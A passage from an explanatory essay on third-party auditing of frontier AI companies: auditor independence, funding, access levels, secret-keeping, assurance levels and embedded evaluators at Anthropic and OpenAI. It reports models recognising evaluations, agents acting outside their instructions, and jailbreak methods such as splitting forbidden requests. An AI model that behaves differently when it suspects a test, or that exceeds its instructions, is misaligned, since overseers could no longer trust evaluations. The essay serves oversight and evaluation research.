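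A company's accounts describe a past year, but an AI system can change enough within days or weeks to make an audit misleading. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state which model version and safeguards each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse when these change significantly. But there is no agreement on how large a change should count. Changes to the system would also complicate back-checks. In Gujarat, the median back-check took place ten days after the audit, and an AI company might alter its system in that time. A second auditor would need access to a preserved copy of what the first one tested.

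AI auditors also have very few potential clients. Rules for financial auditors typically treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. If an AI auditor's only income came from five clients paying equal fees, each would provide 20%, which exceeds both thresholds. The auditor would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15%, and eleven to get below 10%.

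There may not be enough leading AI companies for auditors to keep each client below 15% of their fees. Brundage and colleagues mention safety policies from seven: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. One auditor could meet the limit by working for all seven, but then no other auditor could meet it with only these clients. An auditor with five frontier clients could also earn half its fees elsewhere, bringing each client down to 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest taking on other kinds of client or setting a higher limit for AI. A higher limit would be more practical, but it would permit the dependence that the rule is supposed to prevent. And as Enron shows, a client that provides a small share of a firm's revenue can still matter a lot to the people auditing it.

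### Licences and accreditation

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues considered licensing auditors who had completed standard training. They doubted this was feasible because AI methods and uses vary so much, but suggested that licences might work better for a narrow specialism, such as attacks that fool machine-learning models. A licence can keep out people who lack basic skills, and the threat of losing it gives auditors a reason to behave well. But training requirements could quickly become outdated and would shrink a pool of experts that is already too small. Many of Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they were certified.

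By 2026, Brundage and colleagues were more optimistic. They called for an accreditation programme with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and extra credentials for specialist areas such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, so academics and students could take part. This addresses much of the 2020 worry about variety, since nobody would need to be an expert in everything. However, the AI evaluation community would develop the programme, and it could be tempted to set standards that suit its existing members.

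By contrast, a draft bill from Anthropic would not require evaluators to hold a licence, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Politico had published the confidential draft that month. Not requiring a licence would make it easier for new organisations to enter a field that badly needs them, and would avoid fixing requirements in law before anyone knows which skills matter most. But regulators could not revoke the licences of evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to their clients, so the law would need some other way to deal with them. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic would also be subject to the evaluations, which is a reason to examine its proposals for evaluators closely.

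### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want policymakers to create an AI version of the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit that sets standards, inspects audits and withdraws accreditation from bad auditors. A government would give final approval to its standards. As a private body, it could pay higher salaries than government agencies. To limit industry capture, its board would include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint members.

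An overseer could inspect an audit by having a different auditor repeat it with the same access. This is similar to a back-check, and is probably the strongest argument for an overseer, because it could expose a lenient auditor before a disaster happens. It would work better for a test of a model than for a judgement about a company's safety culture, where the second auditor may just have a different opinion. But an overseer would need legislation, and would compete with auditors and AI companies for the same few experts. The PCAOB's experience suggests that inspectors can keep finding poor work for years without ending it.

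Brundage and colleagues also recommend some simpler protections. The person leading an audit should not own shares in the company, and people moving between AI companies and auditors should wait before working on audits that involve their former employer. These rules are harder to apply in AI than in finance because many experts have worked for, or own part of, the companies that need auditing. Recent employees could instead do narrow technical tasks under someone else's leadership. Lead auditors might also have to sign their findings personally, which has improved results in financial auditing. This seems particularly useful in light of Enron, because the person who makes the decision would bear some of the damage to reputation from a bad audit.

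### Who should pay

None of these measures removes the basic problem that an auditor may want the audited company to hire it again. Brundage and colleagues list several other sources of money:

- **Insurers** lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate audits. But some are already excluding AI-related harms from their policies, and an insurer has little financial reason to investigate a harm it does not cover.
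- **Business customers** in high-stakes industries could pay, since they need to know whether a system is reliable. They may care less about harm to people outside the business, and each could wait for another customer to pay for an audit that benefits them all.
- **A fund run by a regulator** could pay auditors without asking for the company's approval. It could also expose them to political pressure, especially if the same officials choose the auditors.
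- **A levy on the industry** would spread the cost, and even a small one could pay for many more audits. If the industry controls the fund, though, auditors may still worry about upsetting it.

The fund and the levy come closest to what worked in Gujarat, provided someone other than the company also chooses the auditor. If a company can still pick from a list, auditors will compete to be picked, even if someone else pays them. Random assignment would be harder in AI because few organisations have the necessary skills, and an auditor who specialises in biological weapons cannot easily replace one who specialises in computer security. An independent body could at least choose among qualified auditors.

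Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence of how well the alternatives work. In January 2026 they called for urgent research and for progress towards other forms of payment by the end of the year, before AI auditing grows and companies get used to choosing and paying their own auditors.

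## What auditors may see, and how secrets are protected

Even an honest auditor needs evidence, so in the 2020 report Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors "privileged and secured access" to what companies keep private, while outsiders get only the auditor's conclusion. They settled few of the practical questions. For example, they left the task force to work out how auditors should handle proprietary data, although companies were unlikely to open their files until someone had worked that out.

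Four of the report's other mechanisms could help an auditor learn more while the company reveals less:

- **Audit trails**, the logs that a developer keeps, let an auditor check whether the model a company tested is the one it released, provided nobody could edit the logs afterwards.
- **Interpretability** research could give an auditor a way to read the billions of numbers inside a model. Brundage and colleagues wanted it to focus on supporting risk assessment and auditing.
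- **Encrypted computation** works on data without decrypting it. In principle, an auditor could run a secret test on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material, but the calculations are far slower than ordinary ones.
- **Secure enclaves** are protected areas of a chip that hide data even from the machine's owner and can produce signed proof of which program ran.

The nonprofit OpenMined later tried an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. In place of real secrets, the pilot used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and a public set of biology questions. GPT-2 is much smaller than a frontier model, so the pilot tested the procedure but not whether it would work at full scale. Enclaves are also better suited to tests that both sides agree on in advance than to open-ended investigations, in which auditors learn what to look for as they go.

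### Access to models, documents and staff

With **black-box** access, an auditor can send a model requests and read its answers, as any customer can. **Gray-box** access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it gave to different words. With **white-box** access, the auditor can also see the model's weights, architecture and activations, the values the network computes as it handles a request.

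In January 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the black-box access outside testers usually had at the time. An auditor who can only send requests to a model has to find failures largely by trial and error. With access to the weights, the auditor can calculate which changes to a request would push the model towards a forbidden answer, and can briefly retrain the model to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use.

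Companies worry that auditors might leak a model's weights, which are valuable to thieves. Casper and colleagues replied that auditors don't need their own copy of the weights. The company can run the auditor's tools on its own computers and send back the results, or let the auditor work on site.

Auditors can't verify some claims through white-box access to a model. Its weights wouldn't show, for example, that managers ignored a warning before releasing it, so an auditor would need documents and interviews to find out. Brundage and colleagues recommended giving auditors access to governance records, staff and figures on how a company allocates its computing power, in proportion to what the audit covers.

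By 2026 people were also arguing about when auditors should get access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. According to Apollo, tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of 2026, one of several cases in which AI agents acted outside their instructions.

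### Models that suspect a test

Behavioural tests are useful only if a model acts in them roughly as it would in ordinary use, and that assumption has become much less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

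A model can consider this possibility without changing its behaviour, so the figure does not make the tests worthless. But take the fictional company from earlier, whose model produced no working attack code in 3,000 attempts. Suppose the model suspected a test in 96% of those attempts, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 120 attempts would then be informative about ordinary use. Even if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be about an 89% chance of seeing no failures in 120 attempts, so the company would have almost no evidence for its claim.

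White-box access may help, because an auditor could look for internal activity that accompanies a model's suspicion that it is being tested, suppress that activity and see whether the model behaves worse. Records of real use also help, but an auditor who has to reach a conclusion before release won't have them. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers said they would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used it for weeks without major incidents.

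### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that people reading an audit know how much confidence it justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can speak mainly about one system. At the higher levels they take less for granted and examine more of the company. The fictional company's claim was that its model produces working attack code in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. The levels might apply to it as follows:

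- **AAL-1** means a few weeks of testing with limited access. The auditor sends its own requests, reads the company's account of its tests and asks questions. It could discover that splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts defeats the safeguards. It would probably not notice if the company had supplied a safer version of the model.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more private information and relies less on the company's statements. The auditor might read the original test logs and interview the engineers, and so learn that the company weakened a safeguard a week after the test. A careful forgery of the logs could still fool it.
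- **AAL-3** leaves fewer of the company's assertions unchecked. The auditor might take its own copy of the public model and compare the logs with separate records of computing use. Anyone faking the result would have to make all of these agree.
- **AAL-4** involves continuous checking, and should let the auditor rule out any deception large enough to matter. It might require chips that prove which model they are running. Even then, the auditor would have ruled out a lie about the failure rate, not an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

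In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They did not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 was technically or organisationally feasible yet, and wanted companies, governments and philanthropists to pay for research and early trials.

The levels are useful because a company could say "an independent auditor tested our model" at any of them. A company at AAL-1 may have done nothing wrong, but the audit gives little assurance that it is telling the truth.

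### Keeping the secrets

Each auditor with deep access adds another way for secrets to leak. METR (2026) lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its outputs. It also gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

Attackers have already tested these precautions. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that someone stole a key to METR's account for public models in March 2026 and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. AI companies therefore have a real reason to be careful about what they send an auditor, though that reason may also be convenient for them.

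Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They might do this in a clean room, a controlled workspace from which they cannot take copies. An AI system could also summarise documents that are too sensitive to share, although the auditor would need a way to check that the summary leaves out nothing important.

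The public version of an audit will usually have passages missing. Brundage and colleagues want the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, to get the full text. The auditor can tell everyone else whether the cuts are fair. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR considered what Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts were reasonable given the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR thought that none of the five cuts removed much that would improve public understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

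A company can also protect a secret by refusing to show it to the auditor. The auditor should then count the refusal against the claim being audited, or at least decline to endorse the claim. Otherwise the company would benefit from withholding the records that look worst. But an auditor can ask for information it doesn't need, so the two sides need a way to settle disputes about relevance.

### METR at Anthropic

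Anthropic argued in its sabotage report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. METR read the full text and a draft of an internal critique, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. Some answers led METR to drop or soften a criticism. Another answer revealed problems with the method of one set of experiments, which made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in other experiments.

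METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought parts of the argument were weak. For instance, Anthropic's main evidence that the model had limited ability to act autonomously was a small survey of its own employees. The review was also vulnerable to dishonesty. In a similar exercise in 2025, METR had to assume for many claims that Anthropic was answering in good faith.

Companies have had a lot of control over what METR publishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considered whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR could disclose only the non-public facts that the companies approved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or remove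 any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

They had agreed to that work before Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic gave much the same reasons for secrecy as the 2020 report, and wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it did itself. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that six METR researchers received company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

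The first results appeared three weeks later. In its public August risk report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called it "plausible" that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

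Readers still cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second expert's opinion would have been most valuable there.

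Anthropic's October announcement limited redactions to narrow categories set in advance. For the November assessment, METR described a broader right to redact "any non-public information". The terms of a particular assessment therefore matter more than the announcement.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes access with set limits.

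| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Six researchers | Six staff for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| What they see | Internal tools roughly matching those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can cut | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
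| What the evaluator can reveal about limits | Whether it thinks the cuts are justified | How the cuts affect its conclusions | What it asked for and what OpenAI refused |

Transluce will see a model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, which can reveal suspicions or plans that its final answer leaves out. At least one of the models will be used only inside OpenAI. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about such models, so the public will learn nothing directly about the systems that outsiders have the least chance to examine. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions.

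Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against one employee's mistake or grudge, but it also gives the company a say over the kind of evidence most likely to reveal that managers overruled a safety team. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

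Of the other two assessors, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

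Work this deep takes a lot of scarce expertise. If all six people work on it full time, Apollo's pilot alone will take about two person-years to examine one set of risks at one company.

### Can an evaluator criticise its host?

A company that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's staff know this and will hold back. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks, but those examiners work for a government and a bank cannot dismiss them. Gyges adds that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to keep track of a company that employs thousands. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

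Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which answer part of the objection. Anthropic gave up its veto over the METR team's publications and let METR criticise Anthropic's redactions. It also said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. METR then publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which is hard to explain if METR was keeping quiet to preserve its access.

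METR said that models had plausibly crossed a threshold months earlier but agreed that the risk was low, which caused Anthropic some embarrassment. This is weaker evidence about what METR would do if more were at stake. A finding that forced Anthropic to delay a major release could do the company far more harm, and no embedded evaluator has yet published one.

The evaluators' main protection is the right to describe the limits on their work. Apollo Research considers this right essential, and Transluce plans to report every request that OpenAI declines. Such disclosure discourages companies from obstructing evaluators. It does much less to prevent evaluators from holding back, because when they decide not to ask a question, there is no refusal to report. Apollo warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access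 or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

Gyges suggests that Anthropic could have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers. Even a fixed term that the company could not cut short would help, because an evaluator could then publish a damaging finding without immediately losing access, though it might still worry about renewal. Illinois will require annual audits, which should stop large developers from dismissing their auditor and going without one, but may not stop them from choosing a more agreeable auditor the following year.
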